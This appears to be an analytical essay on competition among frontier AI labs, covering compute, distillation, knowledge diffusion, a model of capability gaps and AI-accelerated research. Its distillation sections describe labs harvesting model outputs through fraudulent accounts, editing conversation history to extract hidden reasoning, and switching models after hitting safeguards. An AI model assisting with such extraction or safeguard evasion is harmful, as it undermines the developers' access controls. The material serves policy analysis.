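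The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 154.6 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had reached four months earlier. By the time of Muse Spark's release, OpenAI's best model scored 157.9. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) placed the new model fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did well on health questions and images but worse on coding and agentic work, according to *Life After Llama*.

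According to labindex, Meta took nine months to rebuild its methods from scratch before scaling them up, and Muse Spark then reached Llama 4 Maverick's level with a tenth of the compute. If that figure is right, the new methods gained Meta as much as using ten times the compute with the old ones would have.

Several stronger models followed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) had Meta tied with SpaceXAI for third among American labs in August, and by early September a preview version of Muse Spark 1.3 was behind only two Anthropic models. Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. (Artificial Analysis has rescaled this index, so that Muse Spark's 52 in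 April had become 43 by August. Ranks can be compared across those months, but scores cannot.)

Meta had come close to the lead 14 months after it began to overhaul its AI work. However, a high rank on one index does not establish an overall lead, and GPT-6 Astra was then ahead of every other released model on the ECI.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives part of the credit to scale. Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and started from larger base models than Muse Spark's. It compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on the others. This is weak evidence, because Meta chose both groups of tasks. But if Meta is right, its spending achieved little until it fixed its poor methods, and a good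 deal more afterwards.

### Google

Google had money, chips and some of the field's best researchers when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Its researchers had invented the transformer five years earlier. Yet its rival chatbot, Bard, began badly. An advertisement in February 2023 showed Bard making a false claim about a space telescope, and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March, a week after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

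Google first led the ECI in March 2025, two years after Bard's launch, but only briefly. Gemini 3 Pro put it back on top that November, making it "the AI lab to beat", according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. That lead was also brief, and by spring 2026 most of the attention had shifted to Anthropic.

Google started badly despite its wealth, but the money let it survive two years of trailing its rivals without having to persuade outside investors to keep funding it. Alphabet's capital spending rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025. As with Meta, only part of that spending went to its frontier lab.

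Google's spending did not keep it in the lead either. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI led the American labs on the Intelligence Index, and Meta and SpaceXAI tied for third, so Google was fifth at best. Google has since begun to release its Gemini 4 models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) said in November that Google's releases were accelerating.

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, expects Google to benefit further from its resources. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, owns the cloud they run in, and can offer its models through its search engine and phones, which Pejic argues will let it spend more and more on better models. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than Epoch AI's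 central estimate of all the compute that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025, though Google's rivals also use TPUs.

Pejic also writes that "cash often translates linearly to model quality", but says in the same article that the models from Meta and SpaceX, both very rich companies, lack clout in the market. The relationship isn't linear either, since a lab has to multiply its compute, rather than add a fixed amount, to get the same gain on the ECI again.

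### Anthropic and OpenAI

The two labs now in front, Anthropic and OpenAI, have two of the largest budgets. If money mattered little, one would expect some of the best models to come from labs with modest budgets. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter.

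According to Pejic's figures, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion that quarter and an operating loss of about $13.6 billion (24 times Anthropic's $567 million). Its operating costs were therefore about $24 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17.5 billion. Pejic warns that the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable, but OpenAI probably spent more in total.

Anthropic started from much further back. At the end of 2025 it had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute by Epoch AI's central estimates, and the two companies were arguing over the gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less" than some others. OpenAI told investors that it had a large compute advantage. taekim sided with OpenAI in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and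 predicted that underestimating demand would hurt Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that investors seemed to prefer Anthropic's approach in April 2026, when there was less demand for OpenAI's shares.

Both sides were partly right. Despite its smaller budget, Anthropic drew level with OpenAI on the ECI by June and took a five-point lead in November. But it then had to rely on the expensive short-term contracts that led to its third-quarter loss. Anthropic's success shows that a lab can overtake a rival with about one and a half times its compute, but it is little evidence of whether a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could do the same.

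### Explanations for the differences

xAI started late, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its trouble, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are as young as xAI and got much more out of each unit of compute. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and Anthropic's founders brought much of their know-how from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on GPT-3. Google started long before any of these labs.

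Organisation seems to have mattered at Google and Meta, since both recovered after reorganising their research, although neither did so quickly. At xAI, half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026. Departures like these can deprive a lab of know-how and slow its work, but they may be a result of disappointing models rather than a cause.

Data may also have played a part. Meta bought a stake in a company that prepares data, and xAI revised its fine-tuning examples before Grok 4.8's reinforcement learning. There is no measurement of either change's effect.

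Research judgement is harder to observe from outside, but Grok 4 gives some indication of it. xAI did a huge training run although it had the fewest chips of the five labs, while OpenAI did a smaller run and kept far more capacity for other work. In hindsight OpenAI's choice looks better, though it was also easier for OpenAI because it had so many more chips.

Meta changed its staff, methods, data and data centres within about a year, so we cannot tell from its recovery which change helped most. In each case, the lagging lab could raise money faster than it could turn that money into good research. Google took two years after releasing Bard to gain its first lead, and Meta took 14 months to get near the front.

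### How much a few cases can show

People remember Grok 4 and Llama 4 because they were expensive disappointments. Labs that fail for lack of money attract less attention, because they often stop before training a model that anyone would compare with the best. When Amazon hired the founders of Adept, an American start-up building AI agents, in June 2024, Adept said that continuing to develop its own large models would have required a great deal of fundraising. Inflection, another start-up, raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but the following March Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. Leaving such companies out of a list of failures makes money look less important than it is.

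The table covers all five big labs, to avoid picking only surprising cases. It compares Epoch AI's estimate of each lab's compute at the end of 2025 with the ECI of a strong model the lab released in the first half of 2026.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
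| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The labs rank in the same order on total compute and results, except that Google and Anthropic swap places. Two unrelated orderings of five labs would agree this closely only about 4% of the time. So total compute predicted the results fairly well, even though the size of a single training run did not.

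However, this agreement is fragile. The ranges for compute overlap, so Google may have had less than Anthropic. On the Intelligence Index in August 2026, Anthropic came first, OpenAI second, Meta and SpaceXAI tied for third, and Google was last of the five. By that measure, compute and results are barely connected. Any connection may also partly run in the other direction, because the compute figures include the chips that serve customers, and a lab with a good model has more customers.

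The date of the comparison matters just as much, because a data centre takes a year or more to build, so some of the money that a lab reports spending this year cannot affect its models until next year or later. At the end of 2024 it would have been premature to judge Google as a company that had spent a fortune without ever leading. It would also have been premature to judge Meta in March 2026, when it would have looked worse because it had spent billions of dollars on staff and had not released a model for almost a year.

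The same may be true of xAI. If Musk's latest forecast is right, Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 in early 2027. xAI's spending would then have paid off late, but xAI would lead only if Grok 5 also beat whatever Anthropic and OpenAI had released by then.

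## How a leader's methods reach its rivals

A lab that struggles to turn money into good research can try to reuse another lab's. The leader's discoveries reach its rivals through published papers, the products it sells, staff who change jobs, and the text its models write. Copying takes time and money, and economists measured both in other industries long before AI labs existed.

### How fast industrial secrets leaked

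In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield reported on a survey of 100 American firms in 13 industries. Rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, they typically learned in detail how it worked within about a year. They found out from staff who changed jobs, talk between engineers, shared suppliers and customers, and patents, and by taking products apart.

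A rival that knows how a product works must still develop and produce its own version. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, counting everything from research to starting up production. In about one in seven cases, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that was not in its patents. Even so, rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

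By this standard, open-weight models that trail the public frontier by two to seven months follow it quickly. But a new chemical could earn money for many years, whereas a leading AI model has typically ranked first for about seven weeks, so a few months of secrecy can last for its entire time in the lead.

### Papers, products and people

Publishing a method makes it available to every rival at once. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Followers publish useful methods too. DeepSeek described MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Any richer lab could start testing these methods the day they were published.

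When a lab does not publish, rivals can study its product and public behaviour. Cloutier and colleagues point out that there were public signs of OpenAI's work on reasoning before o1 appeared. The company had published a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that plan ahead in games. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

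Employees who move to a rival bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Their contracts forbid them to pass on secrets, but California law voids most agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor, and they still remember what did not work. Even with these hires, a rival needs time to build a model, as Meta found after its 2025 recruiting drive.

Researchers also move both to and from the leading labs. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for the much smaller French lab Mistral, while others leave poorer labs and universities for the richest companies, which can pay more. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

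### Learning that something can be done

A breakthrough shows a lab's rivals that an expensive line of research can work, which nobody knew before, and they may then put far more effort into it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy did it 46 days later.

In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any other program, but described its design only in outline. About seven months later, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, its own program based on what was known about AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2's architecture and training methods on the same day, too late for the team to use them.

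RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. Its average score on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones was 80.3%, as read off a chart by Epoch AI, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that the academics who built RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, so the missing details of AlphaFold 2's method may not explain the whole gap.

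Rivals replicated o1 faster, though the delay depends on what counts as replication. OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. On SemiAnalysis's tests, an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. A rival could therefore have a working version of the method long before it had an equally good product. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delays longer.

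### How distillation works

Papers and hiring transfer methods, whereas distillation transfers some of a finished model's abilities. A lab that wants to distil a stronger model, the "teacher", into its own "student" does roughly the following:

1. It collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
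3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's worked solutions, which it might otherwise have needed many attempts to find. In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contains more information than the single token the teacher chose. An outsider who pays for access usually gets only the text, without these probabilities.

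Labs can use a teacher model in other ways too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes labs using Claude to generate practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI gives the results on three tests: AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

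| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the 7B student scores within five points of its teacher, R1, which has five times as many active parameters. But the student gets 7.2% of the problems wrong, more than twice R1's 2.7%. On the other two tests, it scores more than 20 points below R1. The smallest student does little better on GPQA Diamond than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A small model can evidently learn a way of solving mathematics problems more easily than broad scientific knowledge.

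### The accusations of 2026

American labs accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models without permission on a very large scale. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to congressional testimony by the policy researcher Yusuf Mahmood.

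Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had traced the accounts through technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, Lawfare reported.

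In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven labs. The seventh, SenseTime, is missing from the table because Anthropic gives no count for it.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
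| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |

These counts do not measure how much training data each lab gained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

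The accused labs have said little in public about the details. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

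The sharpest dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the charge and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

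A White House official accused Kimi, Moonshot's model, of secretly learning from Anthropic. Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked in response that the company must have set a Guinness record by training a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, but Anthropic suspended access within days, so Moonshot had little more time with it than Xia suggested. This timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, though it could have added some of them in the last stage of training.

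In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data for K3, and called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. But the advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. Anthropic itself reported the same month that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the requests it relayed to Opus models, not Fable.

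Anthropic's own traffic is good evidence that Chinese labs collected Claude's outputs in bulk. How much their models improved as a result is much less certain, because Anthropic cannot see the labs' training runs. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the answer.

Outsiders can look for signs that one lab trained on another's outputs by comparing the words and phrases their models overuse. One such analysis, cited by Epoch AI, suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this analysis, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

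### Whether copying can replace compute

*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI doubts that such a lab will invent new methods faster than the leaders, and expects replicating their methods to help only modestly. Distillation might let the lab reach similar abilities with several times less compute. Epoch AI therefore tentatively guesses that copying reduces the tenfold disadvantage severalfold but does not eliminate it.

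The evidence that distillation saves several times the compute is thin, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Judging by the Qwen results, it saves several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and a hundred times or more on MATH. This large gap suggests that neither figure applies to a model's abilities in general. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. GPT-5-mini was probably distilled from the larger GPT-5. People comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but GPT-5-mini does clearly worse on some other tests.

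Epoch AI begins its case against full catch-up by noting that leaders also copy followers. They read followers' papers, can download their open-weight models, and hire their staff. This weakens the idea that copying is a special advantage of poorer labs, though the benefits may still be unequal. Followers have more to learn from the leader than the leader has from them, and distillation mostly transfers capabilities from stronger models to weaker ones. But a rich lab may gain more from a given method, because some methods work better at larger scale.

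Economic research also suggests that knowledge from rivals is a limited substitute for a firm's own spending. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. But market value is a poor measure of a model's capability, so the estimate is of little use for judging the effect of a tenfold gap in compute.

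The time needed for training is a stronger objection. Epoch AI argues that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would advance. The record on the ECI has risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5, so a three-month delay would put the follower nearly five points behind.

Distillation can shorten this delay because a lab can take a model it has already pretrained and train it on new examples. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start collecting data from a new model almost as soon as it is released. Training on the data still takes time, and large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

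It is less clear how narrow distilled models are. Epoch AI warns that they may do well on the tests their makers targeted but worse elsewhere. Even Kratsios, in an April memo reported by ASIS International, claimed only that copied products can appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks. Anthropic, by contrast, says a student model that learns a teacher's reasoning can improve in areas the copied exchanges hardly mention. Both can be true, because reasoning habits may carry over to new subjects while factual knowledge does not.

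Imitation does not replace a lab's own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, citing Nathan Lambert, notes that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many environments. A lab that distills a rival's model therefore still has to build the environments and pay for the training, which fits Mansfield's finding that imitators spent most of what the innovator had spent.

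Epoch AI's conclusion seems about right, though a lab that narrows its disadvantage can still do well. If copying reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage to the equivalent of 2.5-fold, the lab with less compute would have the better model about a third of the time, given the spread in efficiency that the MIT study found between models. This estimate is rough because it treats total compute as training compute. It also assumes that the leader lets its rivals use its best model.

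### What leaders do to slow copying

The simplest way for a leading lab to keep its methods from rivals is to publish less. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, so rivals had to work that out for themselves. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking and improving the lab's methods, and researchers who want public credit may prefer to work elsewhere. If every lab kept its methods secret, the leader would also lose a source of ideas.

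Anthropic has also made Claude's outputs less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. Since Fable 5.1, new customers who use the model through their own software cannot alter the earlier parts of a conversation that its reasoning depends on, because some labs had done this to make Claude reveal the reasoning. These restrictions also affect honest developers, who cannot inspect the full reasoning when something goes wrong and sometimes have good reasons to edit a long conversation.

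Other measures control who gets access. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, bans accounts, and can require customers to prove their identity, but banned labs often come back. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would make the copied data less valuable. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without being told.

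Stronger safeguards on one model can lead rivals to copy another instead. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model. The safeguards protected Anthropic's newest work but not the American lead as a whole.

Withholding a model from the public prevents distillation even better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Rivals cannot train on the model's answers without access to them, though their staff may still hear how the model was made. But the lab gives up sales that could fund its next model, and a competitor can take the public lead and the customers by releasing a weaker model.

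Rivals can also use a leader's product for their own research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime used it to write the software for its distillation work. Anthropic limited Fable 5's usefulness for machine-learning research to keep competitors from speeding up their work with it. The restriction was controversial, and Anthropic later replaced it with milder measures. Many people who want help with machine learning are ordinary paying customers, and a lab that makes its model worse for them gives them a reason to try a competitor's.

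## When a gap closes and when it grows

Whether copying is enough for a follower depends on how fast the follower's own research is. In Gan's model, the capability gap *G* changes at the rate *v* − *a* − *dG* and drifts towards a resting level of (*v* − *a*)/*d*, where *v* is the leader's speed, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *d* the rate of diffusion. If the gap starts at *G*₀, then after time *t* it is

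(*v* − *a*)/*d* + [*G*₀ − (*v* − *a*)/*d*] × e^(−*dt*)

The part in square brackets is how far the gap starts from its resting level. The gap's distance from that level shrinks by the same proportion every year, so the gap moves towards the resting level whether it starts above or below.

### Four followers

As an invented example, suppose a leader is 5 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, and *d* is 1 a year. Copying then gives a follower 5 points a year at first, and less as the gap narrows. The four followers below differ only in the speed of their own research.

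| Follower's own research (points a year) | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Resting level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6 | falls a little further behind |
| 10 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4 | settles 4 points behind |
| 14 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0 | draws near but never passes |
| 15 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −1 | passes after about 1.8 years |

More copying would not help the second follower pass the leader. The follower would settle 2 points behind if *d* were 2 and 0.4 points behind if *d* were 10. It can pass only if its own research becomes faster than the leader's.

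Once the second follower's gap has settled, it gains 14 points a year, the same as the leader, with ten coming from its own research and four from copying. On a chart of test scores, the two labs would look equally fast, with the follower about three and a half months behind. The best open-weight models have trailed by two to seven months, so their developers' research could be much slower than the leaders' even though the lag has been steady.

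The equation assumes smooth progress, but labs advance in jumps as they release new models. A single release has often raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by two or three points. A follower whose resting level is one point behind will therefore sometimes lead, even if its research is slightly slower. The rule is more informative about a lab that is ten points behind than about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been almost level for much of 2026.

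The fourth follower does not pull far ahead after it passes the leader. If the old leader copies it at the same rate, the new leader's lead settles at 1 point. When everyone copies quickly, a lab needs a large advantage in its own research to have even a modest lead.

### What lies behind Gan's twelve months

If the leader halts, *v* is zero and the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *u*)/*d*, where *u* = *dG*₀/*a*

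The ratio *u* compares what the follower gains from copying with what it gains from its own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at *a* + *dG*₀, so its calendar lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

The ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises as copying becomes more important. Once the second follower in the table has settled, its lag is 3.4 months and its catch-up time is 4.0 months.

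Gan takes the follower's six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI. Both numbers are the group's judgements, and Gan works backwards from them to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. If catching up takes twelve months, the simple formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lag, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. In the full model, where progress accelerates, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and at first gets 81% of its progress from copying. Nobody has measured these shares. If the true catch-up time were nine months, copying would matter much less.

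The full model covers the future period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research goes twice as fast when it uses four times as much compute. By the end of the period, a given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start.

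Gan's follower is also very weak on its own. At the same capability and date, its research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, the speed the leader would reach with 1.7% of its own research compute. xAI, the smallest of the five big American labs, had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The calibration therefore fits a distant follower that depends on the leader's ideas better than the leader's closest competitors. Gan also considers a follower that copies nothing but has as much compute as the leader. Starting six months behind, it catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve.

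Halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9 months to the twelve, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would add 1.5. On these numbers, secrecy and a rival's shortage of chips each protect a lead, but not for long.

When progress accelerates, a constant lag in time means a growing gap in capability. Gan measures capability from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. On the full-speed path, a lab exactly six months behind trails by 0.10 in month 6 and by 0.71 in month 18. The follower still matches the leader's earlier pace, but the leader gains far more capability in the last six months than in the first six.

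### When a lead feeds on itself

The simple equation treats the leader's speed as fixed. People who expect a lead to last usually believe that being ahead makes a lab faster. One can add this to the equation by supposing that each point of lead raises the leader's speed by *b* points a year. The gap then changes at the rate

*v* − *a* − (*d* − *b*)*G*

In the second follower's case, *v* is 14, *a* is 10 and *d* is 1. If *b* is 0.5, the gap settles at 8 points instead of 4. If *b* is 1.2, the gap keeps growing, from 5 points to about 10 after one year and 26 after three. The dividing line is *b* = *d*, where each point of lead adds as much to the leader's speed as copying adds to the follower's.

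Above that line, even a follower with faster research of its own can lose. If the follower's own speed is 15 and *b* is 1.2, a leader keeps pulling away if it is more than 5 points ahead and loses its lead if it is less than 5 points ahead. This would explain how one model generation could decide a race, as Anthropic told investors in 2023. But the loop must be strong enough to outweigh diffusion, and the existence of a loop does not show that it is.

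### How much AI speeds up AI research

In the most widely discussed loop, better AI helps a lab do AI research. Estimates of its strength have varied widely, partly because they measure different things. After Anthropic began using Claude Mythos in 2026, its employees informally estimated that it sped up their work about fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated a "serial speedup" of 1.55, roughly as if the staff worked one and a half times as fast.

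People can badly misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a reason to treat the fourfold figure with caution.

The estimates may also differ because AI speeds up only part of the work. Kwa's analysis tries to infer the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from how much code they produce. A commenter on it describes the limiting case, in which researchers spend half their time coding and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double their output. Coding four times as fast would make them 1.6 times as productive, close to Greenblatt's figure.

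When a lab's staff work faster, its progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. In the simple model Tadepalli used, progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55. Multiplying labour by 4 makes progress 2.1 times as fast, and multiplying it by 1.55 makes progress 1.3 times as fast.

A newer estimate is based on results instead of staff time. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3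 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

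These results surprised some experts. Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had said in a public document in August that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document was worded less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

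The doubling is uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that the data also fit a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The distinction matters because diffusion erodes the lead from a one-off jump, while permanently faster progress raises the level at which the gap settles. METR argues that the data rule out a jump with no acceleration at all, but how much of Anthropic's gain would last depends on the mix of the two.

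METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. This may be because Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. Bot Mutiny describes two other explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its rivals could still learn something useful about how it does research.

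### Why a speed-up is not yet a lead

A loop widens the gap only if it helps the leader more than the follower. OpenAI also uses AI in its research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much staff use coding agents, how many experiments they run, and how fast the company's models improve on its own version of the ECI.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of both labs in the earlier example, to 28 and 20 points a year. If the rate of diffusion stays the same, the resting gap doubles from 4 points to 8. But the leader now covers 8 points in the time it used to take to cover 4, so the follower is still about three and a half months behind. If diffusion also speeds up, for instance because AI agents are good at figuring out how a rival's method works, the lag shrinks.

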